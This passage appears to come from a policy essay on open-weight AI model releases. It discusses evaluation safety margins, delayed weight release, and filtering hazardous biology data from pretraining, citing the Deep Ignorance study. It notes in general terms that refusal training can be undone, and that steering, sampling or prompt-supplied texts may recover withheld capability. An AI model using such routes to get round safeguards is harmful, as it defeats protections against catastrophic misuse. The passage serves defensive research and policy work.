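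Nobody has a good record of such gains for the tests that matter most. Most experiments in this field tested models on mathematics, and the gains varied enormously between models and between easy and hard problems. A margin based on AIME could be far too large for biology, where missing knowledge is often the obstacle, and too small for hacking, where a program can check thousands of attempts. A model's score may also be a poor guide to risk when it is close to the danger threshold, because a modest rise in reliability can make a long attack much more likely to succeed.

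A wide margin could keep strong open models from the hospitals, universities and start-ups that rely on them. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months on most estimates, so if developers had to leave a margin equal to a year of progress, they might have to withhold every strong open model. It seems sensible to use a wide margin only where the possible harm is catastrophic and hard to reverse, and to judge other risks by what attackers can already download.

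Delaying the release of the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.4, can replace some of the guesswork with evidence. While the model is available only as a hosted service, outside researchers could try new sampling methods through the API, and the company could watch for misuse while it could still respond. But researchers could not try steering vectors or logit arithmetic unless the company gave some of them access to the weights. A government institute such as AISI would be well placed to do this testing, since it already tests both open and closed models.

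### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold such knowledge, but an attacker can undo that training. There is much less to recover if the relevant texts were never in the training data. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data for gpt-oss, using filters it had developed for an earlier model.

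In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with texts related to biological threats filtered out. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about such threats and showed no visible loss in unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards could withstand. This is strong protection for an open-weight model, though a group with enough text and compute could presumably train them for longer.

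Filtering should withstand steering and sampling particularly well, because neither adds facts to a model's weights. No experiment seems to have tested this directly. Running power sampling and a reasoning vector on the filtered models would test it with little compute, since the models are small and already published.

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information supplied in its prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they gave filtered models the relevant texts. An attacker could do the same with a search engine, and better reasoning might help the attacker because the model would have to combine what it found. A web search can't supply facts that aren't online, and it leaves a record with the search company, but many hazardous papers are public.

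Filtering is also much harder for hacking than for biology. A developer can remove papers about dangerous viruses without losing much that most users need. Finding a security flaw takes the same understanding of code as fixing one, so a filter strict enough to prevent attacks would probably make the model a worse programmer. Developers also have to filter before training starts, so filtering can't change the strong open-weight models people have already downloaded.
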